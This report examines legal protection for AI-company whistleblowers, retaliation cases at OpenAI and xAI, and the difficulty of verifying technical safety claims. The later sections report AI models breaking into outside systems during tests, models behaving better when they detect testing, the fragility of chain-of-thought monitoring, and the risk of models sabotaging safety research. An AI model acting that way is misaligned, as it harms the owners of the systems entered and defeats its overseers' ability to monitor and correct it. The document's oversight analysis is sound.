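*Kraus* also concerned a breach of the law, whereas for safety reports the statute refers to health or safety that is "likely to be endangered". People can be endangered without being hurt. Someone who stores explosives in a block of flats endangers the residents even if the explosives will probably never go off. On this reading, Dana has to show that a release would probably expose people to a serious risk, not that it would probably kill them. An employer would answer that every car and kitchen knife exposes people to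 some risk, so a risk must reach some threshold to count as a danger. The statute gives no figure for that threshold.

### The epidemic and the dosage errors

The European Union and the United Kingdom apply different tests to Dana's reports on the 2 per cent risk of an epidemic and on the medical feature's dosage errors.

| Route | 2% risk of an epidemic | Ten likely injuries |
|---|---|---|
| EU: report to the company or an authority | Depends on whether the company is breaching its duty to assess and reduce risks | Depends on whether the feature breaches product-safety or other listed EU law |
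| EU: telling the public | Also depends on whether a 2% risk of irreversible harm is enough | The danger is probably imminent, but she still needs a breach |
| UK: report to the company | Depends on whether "endangered" means exposed to a risk or probably harmed | Very probably protected, because injury to somebody is likely |

In the EU, the 2 per cent figure matters less than how the company handled the risk. If the company examined the risk properly and added adequate safeguards, it may have complied with the act, in which case Dana has no breach to report, however many people an epidemic might kill. If the company ignored the risk, she can report that failure even though the epidemic will probably never happen. If the release is nine days away and nobody plans to assess the risk, the breach is "very likely to occur".

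She can't yet use the AI Act's high-risk rules for the dosage errors, because those rules don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. She would have to rely on older law. Software that recommends doses probably counts as a medical device, and product safety is one of the areas the directive lists.

British law gives the clearest answer on the dosage errors. Suppose 100,000 people use the feature and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury. No particular user is likely to be hurt, but the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.9999^100,000, or more than 99.99 per cent, which satisfies even the *Kraus* test. The epidemic has only a 2 per cent chance of hurting anyone, so if a court requires probable harm, Dana fails the test, even if the epidemic could kill a million people.

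If she works in London, she may be able to avoid this problem, because British law also protects reports about breaches of foreign law. She could tell her manager that the company is likely to breach the EU's AI Act and leave the probability of an epidemic out of the legal argument. Sending the same report to the AI Office would be riskier. Unless the British government has put that office on its list of regulators, she would have to meet the stricter conditions for telling outsiders.

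## What has happened to AI staff who raised concerns?

Several people have lost their jobs at AI companies after raising safety concerns. In the best-known cases, the employer gave another reason, usually that the person had mishandled confidential information. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the stated reason was the real one.

### What the companies promise

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven developers it examined that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI had published the policy in October 2024. In the summer of that year, the Washington Post had reported employees' warnings that the company rushed the safety tests of its latest model. Ten days after that report, five senators asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how the company was checking that it kept its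 public safety commitments, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers From OpenAI*.

OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against staff who raise a concern in good faith, so those who make an honest mistake should be safe. It also allows staff to go to government agencies despite their confidentiality agreements, but gives them no general right to take company information to journalists or private research groups.

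Anthropic has since published a policy as well. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities, it had already promised staff an anonymous channel for reporting "potential" breaches of the plan, so a suspicion is enough, and protection from retaliation. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, which is more than most employers offer. That promise covers criticism but not the release of documents, so if a researcher told a newspaper that Anthropic was being reckless and also handed over test logs, Anthropic could still dismiss the researcher for sharing the logs.

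The other developers have promised less. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report a "possible violation" of the code, company policy or the law. Meta also relies on a general code of conduct. Codes like these deal with bribery and harassment as much as with dangerous models, and they may not cover an engineer's concerns about a legal release. xAI's 2025 risk framework refers to protection for staff who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, which, read literally, excludes a threat that is two years away.

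The good faith that company policies require is easier to show than the reasonable cause that SB 53 requires, but a company can rewrite its own policy, and employees can't count on a court to enforce it like a contract. The companies also promise only not to punish people for reporting. They can still dismiss the same people for something else, so most disputes are about the employer's reason.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

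Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He says he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He showed it to some board members, and HR gave him a warning.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report by The Information that he and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, were fired over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

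His most serious claim is that he was told, in the meeting where he lost his job, that he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

Both sides agree that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns, and he admits sending a document outside the company. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the document was confidential or what anyone said in the meeting. Company politics may also have contributed to his dismissal. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had been involved in a failed attempt to remove Altman. Mowshowitz reports that before the dismissal, interviewers asked Aschenbrenner about his team's "loyalty" and what he had done during that attempt.

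If Aschenbrenner's account of the meeting is right, he would have received only a warning for the document, and he was fired because of the memo. He might still have lost in court, because weak security was probably legal in 2024 and California protected only people who reported suspected lawbreaking. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it, would cover a memo about weak security much more directly.

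### The dispute over adult content, and a lawsuit at xAI

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for how people may use its products. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that she had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic content for adults, telling colleagues that she worried about harm to users and doubted the company could keep adult content away from teenagers.

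OpenAI's stated reason was that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the accusation "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

The public record shows that she raised objections and was dismissed, but not that she was dismissed because of them. Her employer gave a different reason, an accusation about how she treated a colleague, and the safety dispute doesn't help in judging it. To do that, an outsider would need the complaint, the colleague's evidence and the dates on which managers first discussed dismissing her. Even if she could show that she was dismissed for her objections, she would also need to have made a protected disclosure. An executive who calls a lawful product unwise usually hasn't made one, even if she is right, because she is only disagreeing about strategy.

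A former xAI engineer sued the company in June 2026. Filing a lawsuit proves nothing, but the case can produce the evidence that all these disputes lack, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand the other's internal messages before trial. Many disputes never get that far, because employment contracts often send them to private arbitration. Others settle, usually on terms that require both sides to keep quiet.

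### How an employee proves retaliation

An employee who claims retaliation has to show that they made a protected disclosure, that the employer knew or suspected it, and that the employer punished them because of the disclosure. The last part is the hardest to prove because managers seldom put that reason in writing.

Under California law, an employee claiming retaliation has to show only that the disclosure was a *contributing factor*, meaning it played some part in the employer's decision. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons even if the employee had reported nothing. SB 53 uses the same two steps.

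The leading California case is *Lawson v. PPG* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG in Lowe's hardware stores, complained to the company's ethics hotline that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. PPG later fired him, giving poor performance as the reason. A lower court thought he had to prove that this reason was false, but the California Supreme Court held that he didn't. An employee with poor sales figures can still win if the complaint contributed to the decision to fire him and the employer can't show that it would have fired him for the figures alone.

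Some federal statutes work the same way. Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage securities for the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his findings. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, saying it was cutting staff. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not have to prove the bank had acted out of hostility. But the next year an appeals court threw out his jury verdict because the trial judge had let the jury count anything that "tended to affect" the decision to dismiss him, whereas the law requires that an employee's report actually contributed to it.

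Suppose Dana, the engineer with the badly run test, reports a breach of her company's safety framework to the Attorney General. A week later, she breaks company rules by sending test logs to her home email so that she can finish work over the weekend. The company finds the email and fires her. If it gave written warnings to the last four people who sent files home, her report probably made the difference, and she should win. But she will probably lose if it fired all four and none of them had reported anything, even if her manager was glad to see her go.

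The standard of proof matters in close cases. Suppose the evidence leaves a judge 60 per cent sure that the company would have fired Dana for the email alone. That would be enough for the company to win in most civil disputes, where the threshold is anything over 50 per cent, but not under the "clear and convincing" standard, which means something like highly probable.

Since 2024, California law has also presumed retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a report protected by section 1102.5. The employer can rebut the presumption by giving a lawful reason, so its main benefit is that the employee doesn't need direct evidence at the start.

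### Why confidentiality is both a good reason and a good excuse

An AI company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. A leaked description of a new model design could save a rival months of work, and the company can't make it secret again. The leak does just as much damage if it comes from a safety researcher.

But confidentiality rules also give a company an unusually easy excuse for punishing a critic. Safety staff routinely handle secrets, and some have to talk to outside evaluators for their jobs. The rules are broad, and people break them in small ways, such as using the wrong messaging app or forwarding a file to the wrong account. A company that searches a critic's phone therefore has a good chance of finding a violation.

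To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 30 per cent of whom have broken some rule about information. Twenty employees are vocal critics of its safety work, and they break the rules as often as everyone else. If the company investigates only the critics and fires everyone it catches, it will fire about six people, and it can prove that each of them broke a rule. The other 294 or so rule-breakers keep their jobs because the company didn't investigate them.

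Proof of a breach doesn't settle whether the dismissal was retaliation. Deciding that also requires knowing why the company began investigating, whom else it investigated and how it treated others it found in breach.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

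All three had campaigned to keep AI models "monitorable". Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or software can read it for signs that the model is planning something harmful. This check works only while the reasoning stays readable and reflects what the model is doing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) notes that the three had co-authored a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring useful but fragile.

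On 1 September The Information published an article about the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model whose reasoning is reportedly harder to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for its source. It had other reasons for concern, including the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Free Press Journal summarises, security staff called the three into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Some of the chats with him used disappearing messages.

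### What each side says

OpenAI has said little in public. At first it said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan. OpenAI told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The Journal later reported that OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but did not give its use as the sole reason for the dismissals.

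The researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They deny being The Information's source and argue that the article damaged their work, since they were trying to get several companies to agree on limits to designs that can't be monitored. They believe they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required.

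Each of them also described the reason they had been given privately. OpenAI has not confirmed these accounts.

| Person | Reason the person reports being given | The person's answer | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood | His messages to METR, and his instructions |
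| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | Emails with his managers, and the documents he shared |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes | Her request to the IT department, and the access log |

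Neither side disputes that Korbak and Balesni talked to outside safety groups, or that OpenAI wanted some of that to happen. They disagree about whether particular exchanges went beyond what was allowed. Korbak and colleagues write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", whereas OpenAI calls its policies clear. Someone with access to the dated policy documents could probably settle this in a day.

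Wang's case differs because her account involves no outside group. If her account is complete, the dismissal looks harsh, since a company would normally want employees to report such an accident immediately. But this is only her side, and OpenAI told Forlini it had found a number of violations.

Critics saw the dismissals as hypocritical. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Amber Scorah and the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner point out that Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators on 12 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals came two days after he signed.

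The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it proves less than the critics suggest. A company can invite outside auditors in without letting every employee decide what the auditors see, so OpenAI could sincerely want METR inside the company and still object to disappearing messages to Greenblatt. The critics' argument is strongest for Korbak, whose job was to deal with METR. If OpenAI really dismissed him for how he did that job, it should be able to identify the instruction he ignored.

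### Would the law protect them?

On the facts now public, the law probably didn't protect the dismissed staff. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He didn't take a position on whether the dismissals were right.

The two-step test, which is generous to employees, might therefore never apply. A judge asks whether a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal only after the employee has shown that they made one. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak purely for what he told METR, it could admit this in court and still win unless he showed that the disclosure was protected.

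The three would have a better claim if they had also made a protected report inside the company, for example by telling a manager that a planned release would break OpenAI's published safety framework, which SB 53 requires the company to follow. Arguing that the industry should keep its models monitorable isn't enough. All three worked on safety, so they could plausibly be covered employees. They describe disagreeing openly at work, but their letter doesn't allege that OpenAI broke a law or that they reported it for doing so.

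A few facts would decide most of the case:

1. **What the researchers shared.** Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Technical details of an unreleased system would be a serious matter. A general remark that newer models are harder to monitor would not, particularly since OpenAI's own paper on Astra acknowledges that problem.
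2. **Who had agreed to it.** Balesni believed that senior people supported his work with other companies. A manager's written approval would badly damage OpenAI's case, although approval of the project wouldn't necessarily cover every document he shared.
3. **How OpenAI treated other people who did the same.** If half the research staff discuss work on Signal and only three people lost their jobs, the rule looks like an excuse. If OpenAI had previously dismissed a product manager for similar chats, it looks genuine.
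4. **Whether anyone had made a protected report, and when.** A report that reached the people who ordered the investigation before they ordered it would matter a great deal. A report they never heard about couldn't have influenced them.

The disappearing messages make the first of these harder to establish. OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove whether a deleted chat contained secrets. People who handle sensitive material often have good reason to delete messages, since a stolen phone could expose old chats. But deleted messages look bad in a dispute, so staff who expect to have to justify a conversation later would do better to have it on an approved system.

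Greenblatt has worked at Redwood Research, and Nolan reports that OpenAI let Redwood and METR in for six days after the Hugging Face break-in. That makes him a less obviously improper contact than a journalist or a competitor would be, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had authorised these chats.

### What followed

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the dismissals "outrageous" and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. California's attorney general had just issued an investigative subpoena to the company, and the Federal Trade Commission was looking into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both investigations concern the companies' models and safety, not the three dismissals. None of the three researchers appears to have sued or filed a formal complaint so far.

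Korbak and colleagues feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR. By late October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would give details within weeks, but it gave no date.

They also think the affair has frightened their former colleagues. Wang warned that anybody who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The three have an interest in saying this, but it is plausible even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss them. Employees who don't know which exchange OpenAI objected to can only avoid repeating it by talking to outsiders less. OpenAI may have legal and privacy reasons not to publish its evidence about individuals, but it could still tell staff what they may share with evaluators, over which app and with whose permission. This is close to what the researchers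 asked for.

### Jacob Coxon's general warning

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned about where competition might lead the company but did not accuse it of any specific breach. He chose to give up his unvested equity, so losing it wasn't retaliation.

A warning like his carries less legal risk than the conduct OpenAI alleges against Korbak, Wang and Balesni, because it doesn't require confidential documents. But a regulator can do very little with a fear about next year, since there is no existing event whose records it could subpoena. SB 53 would probably not protect such a warning as a report of a specific danger.

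Coxon's warning is better evidence about the industry than about Anthropic. He spent only four months at the company, and outsiders can observe the race between companies for themselves. He added the testimony of someone who had seen the race from inside and was willing to make a sacrifice to leave. That may reasonably persuade people to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic is handling it better or worse than its competitors.

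Collective warnings seem safer still. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a 2026 petition that popularised Wang's term "pacing" for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. There is no public evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for signing. A company can fire three researchers much more easily than 394, and the signatories revealed no secrets.

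### Why these cases can't give a rate

These cases can't show whether AI staff who speak up usually get fired, because they became public mainly as a result of the firings. When Saunders and others got OpenAI to strengthen its preparedness framework, nobody lost a job over it, and the episode is known only because Saunders later wrote about it. Most successful complaints probably never become public.

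Some bad outcomes also stay hidden. An employee may accept a settlement and sign an agreement to stay silent, as hundreds of people may have done under OpenAI's old exit agreements. A manager can punish someone without dismissing them, by moving them to a dull project or leaving them out of meetings. Some people see what happened to a colleague and never raise their own concerns.

Suppose the public knows of five dismissals. The rate would be 10 per cent if 50 people had raised serious concerns, but half a per cent if 1,000 had. Both totals are believable for an industry that employs many thousands of people, and the five cases are not enough to tell which is right. Even a correct rate would mean little unless it were compared with the rate for staff who have never complained, since AI companies dismiss some of them too.

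To measure retaliation, somebody would have to compare the pay, promotions and departures of everyone who used a company's reporting channels with those of similar colleagues who hadn't reported anything, over the year or two after each report. The companies already hold most of this information. California won't have to include what happened to the people who made the reports in its yearly figures on SB 53 reports.

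## How can a disputed technical claim be checked?

An investigator who receives a report from an engineer at an AI company usually knows much less about the model than the engineer or the company. How hard the report is to check depends mostly on what the engineer is claiming. An investigator can read a few emails to find out whether a company skipped a review, but nobody may ever be able to say whether a release was likely to get people killed.

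### Four kinds of claim

A warning about an AI model can contain claims about an event, a measurement, an interpretation and a forecast. Dana, who thinks her company poorly tested whether its model could help a novice make a pathogen, could make all four kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Dana's version | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The company skipped an outside review that it had promised | The written promise, the release date and any emails with the reviewer |
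| Measurement | The model refused most of the test questions | The test logs, or a second run with the same version and settings |
| Interpretation | The score was low because of the refusals, and the model has a dangerous ability | A biologist and an experienced model tester, working with a version that doesn't refuse |
| Forecast | The release will probably help somebody start an epidemic | Nothing beforehand, though specialists can check parts of the estimate |

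Claims that something happened are the easiest to check, but showing that something *didn't* happen is much harder. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. In August, staff gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. An engineer who claimed in July that there was a fourth incident would have been right, even though the company's search had found only three.

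People can agree on a measurement and still disagree about what it means. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In an unpublished version of its report, Anthropic was more hesitant, putting its central estimate just below two and considering a figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An employee would have been wrong to accuse the company of publishing a false number, but would have had a good case for complaining that the public account was more confident than the private one.

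Even the outcome may not show which of two forecasts was better. Suppose Dana puts the chance of an epidemic at 2 per cent, a colleague puts it at 0.02 per cent, and no epidemic follows. Dana gave that outcome a 98 per cent chance and her colleague gave it 99.98 per cent, so it provides little evidence for either estimate. An investigator can learn more by checking the parts of the estimate, for example by having testers try to defeat the safeguards.

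Most warnings depend on several of these claims at once, so the doubts about each one compound. Dana may be 99 per cent sure of what the logs show, 60 per cent sure that the model has the ability if the logs are right, and 30 per cent sure that somebody will use the ability to hurt people if the model has it. She is then only about 18 per cent sure that all three claims are true. She would do better to report the logs as fact and label the rest as her opinion, so that an official who rejects the forecast still has something to investigate.

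### The Challenger data

In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, opposed the launch of Challenger and had to argue for a prediction with incomplete measurements. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments, and the engineers thought that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal a joint in time to hold back the burning gas. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and on that flight soot had leaked past a seal. The temperature was forecast to fall below freezing the night before Challenger's launch. On a conference call that evening, the engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F.

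NASA's managers pointed out that soot had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. If seals leaked in warm weather too, the data didn't show that cold was the cause. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled the engineers and recommended launching, writing to NASA that the temperature data were "not conclusive".

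This was a fair description of the engineers' charts, which focused on flights with damaged seals. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster added the flights without damage. Seals had heat damage on only three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above, but on all four launches at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300 (35 in 10,626).

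So existing records could have settled part of the dispute that evening. The fuller comparison would not have proved that Challenger would break apart, because no shuttle had launched in such cold before. But it would have shown that the engineers' worry was well founded, and the launch could have waited for a warmer day. The lesson for people who report on AI tests is to include the results that didn't worry them. If Dana looks only at the tests with suspiciously low scores, she can't show that refusals cause the low scores.

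The commission's comparison also leaves open who should have had the burden of proof. NASA treated inconclusive data as a reason to launch, but under William Saunders's principle that whoever imposes a risk must show it is acceptable, the same data were a reason to wait. An investigator can check the data, but somebody has to assign the burden of proof first, preferably before anyone knows which side it will favour.

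### GPT-4 in Bing

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without approval from a safety board that the two companies had set up to review such releases.

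Microsoft denied the claim and said the tests in India had not used OpenAI's models. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same week, called the claim Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article and warned that readers who wanted dramatic allegations would be disappointed.

Microsoft later reversed its denial. Its spokesman told the Times that Bing had sent a small amount of traffic to an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Kokotajlo had heard the story second-hand, but he was right about both the model and the missing approval.

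A log showing which model answered the queries and the board's list of approvals would have settled the matter on the first day. Nobody outside the companies could demand either record, so the public had to wait for Microsoft to correct itself. That correction didn't show that the test had endangered anyone. Platformer had paraphrased the complaint as a release "without proper testing". That claim is harder to check than the yes-or-no question of whether a board gave its approval, because people can disagree about what counts as proper.

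### The examples that changed METR's view

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The company published a redacted version and let METR read the internal one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was low as of mid-July. But the reviewers thought it was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

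The internal version gave examples of worrying behaviour by models and described how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. The reviewers concluded from these examples that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld.

A careful outsider who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. If an employee who had seen the examples had told a journalist that the monitoring was weak, but hadn't described the examples, the employee would have sounded like someone with a grudge.

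For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report, so they saw only the examples Anthropic had chosen to include. Someone who worked on the monitoring every day might know of better or worse examples than the ones METR read. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, though it did neither.

### What gets in the way

AI companies divide up knowledge, partly to prevent theft, so the person who ran a test may not know how the safeguards work, and whoever built them may never have seen the test. Dana could sincerely report that nobody had tested the model properly while a team on another floor was doing so. Managers may not know everything either. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap, not noticed earlier, in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous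 requests.

Trade secrets can limit outside checking even when the company cooperates. In November 2026 METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than in previous years. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and some of the removals were hard even to describe without revealing the secrets. Readers could see METR's conclusion but check only part of its reasoning.

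A test result also depends on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question 2 per cent of the time. A tester who asks once will probably not get a usable answer, but one who asks 100 times has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of getting at least one. The two testers could honestly report opposite conclusions about the same model. One usable answer is enough to show that the model has the ability, but finding none may mean only that the tester stopped too early. So Dana's complaint that the testers asked each question once deserves an answer.

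Even skilled testers struggle to show what a model can't do. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to establish one. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. This was a point of dispute when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage.

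Lastly, the agencies that receive reports mostly lack people who can assess them. A lawyer in an attorney general's office can establish that a company broke a written promise, but probably can't tell whether a tester chose sensible questions. Hiring experts would only partly solve this, because they would lack the kind of agreed standards that financial auditors use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

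### Expert advice that reveals no secrets

An employee who isn't sure whether a worry is justified may want to ask somebody outside the company before reporting it. AIWI, the group that supports AI whistleblowers, runs a free service for this called Third Opinion. The employee contacts AIWI anonymously and works out a question that contains nothing confidential. AIWI and the employee then choose independent experts. AIWI sends them the question and passes back their answers.

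Dana might ask, "If a model refuses most of the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge, what can you conclude about its abilities from a low score?" A specialist could answer that without knowing which company she works for. She can go to her manager with more confidence if three specialists say "almost nothing", and she can avoid making an embarrassing accusation if they say that refusals rarely matter for this kind of test.

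The experts can judge only the question she asks. They can't read the logs, so they can't tell her whether she has misunderstood the test or left out something important. She needs to ask a precise question to get a precise answer, but that may reveal the company's methods or point to the few people who could have asked it. The service is therefore most useful for checking interpretations that rest on general knowledge, and of little use for finding out what happened. An official also can't treat the experts' answer as evidence about the company, because they haven't examined any of the company's material.

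### A formal way to dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has formal procedures for its staff to disagree with it. An employee whose agreement is required for a document can decline to agree and explain why in writing. The explanation stays with the document as it goes up to the person who signs it, so that person can't later claim not to have known about the objection.

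An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagrees with an established agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". Managers appoint a panel of people who weren't involved in the decision, including one from a list the employee proposes. The panel studies the records, interviews the employee and writes a report. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff. The NRC can publish the file afterwards if the employee consents.

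Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed one in 2013. He argued that new research on nearby faults showed an earthquake could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown it was safe. The panel disagreed, and in September 2014 the agency rejected his appeal. Peck did get a written answer to his technical argument, and outsiders could read both sides.

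An AI company could copy most of this. Dana would decline to approve the test report, attach a page explaining why, and name one member of a small panel with access to the logs. The company could not release the model until the panel answered. This process would especially suit disputes about interpretation, because the panel could read confidential material without anyone taking it out of the building.

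But Peck's case took more than a year, and Dana has nine days. A company would need a much faster procedure, and would have to wait for the panel to finish before releasing the model. The procedure also requires her to give her name. The greatest weakness is that management appoints the panel and makes the decision. The NRC doesn't sell reactors, whereas an AI company may lose a lot of money if the panel agrees with the dissenter. Publishing the dissent, with the secrets removed, would make it harder for the company to ignore a good argument.

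### Evaluators with inside access

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see the material and publish reasoned conclusions instead.

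Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk team, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or, normally, details of how the models are built. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment. It can't block publication, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, and it makes the final decision on what falls into those categories. METR is allowed to tell the public what access it actually had.

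An employee could show such an evaluator the logs if the company has made clear that this is allowed. The dispute over Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR, which preceded his dismissal from OpenAI, shows why staff need that permission in writing.

Inside access has already revealed things that the companies' own reports didn't show. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it had to assemble records for METR. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research, judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. Evaluators who work with several companies can also compare them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

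But access doesn't guarantee an answer. METR needed more than eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and some fifteen interviews for its November estimate of Anthropic's progress, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Its main measure gave 1.9 times. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Employees who disagreed about whether the pace had doubled or barely changed could each have found some support in the same data.

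*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. An accounting firm with such ties would probably have to turn down the job. METR discloses the ties, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

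Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but METR can still help find out whether a claim is true. It has publicly said that Anthropic's monitoring is weaker than it looks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also explains that, after reading the company's report on automated research, METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to have volunteered either criticism. The more serious problem is that a company with something to hide can decline to invite an evaluator, so the arrangement works least well for the companies that most need checking.

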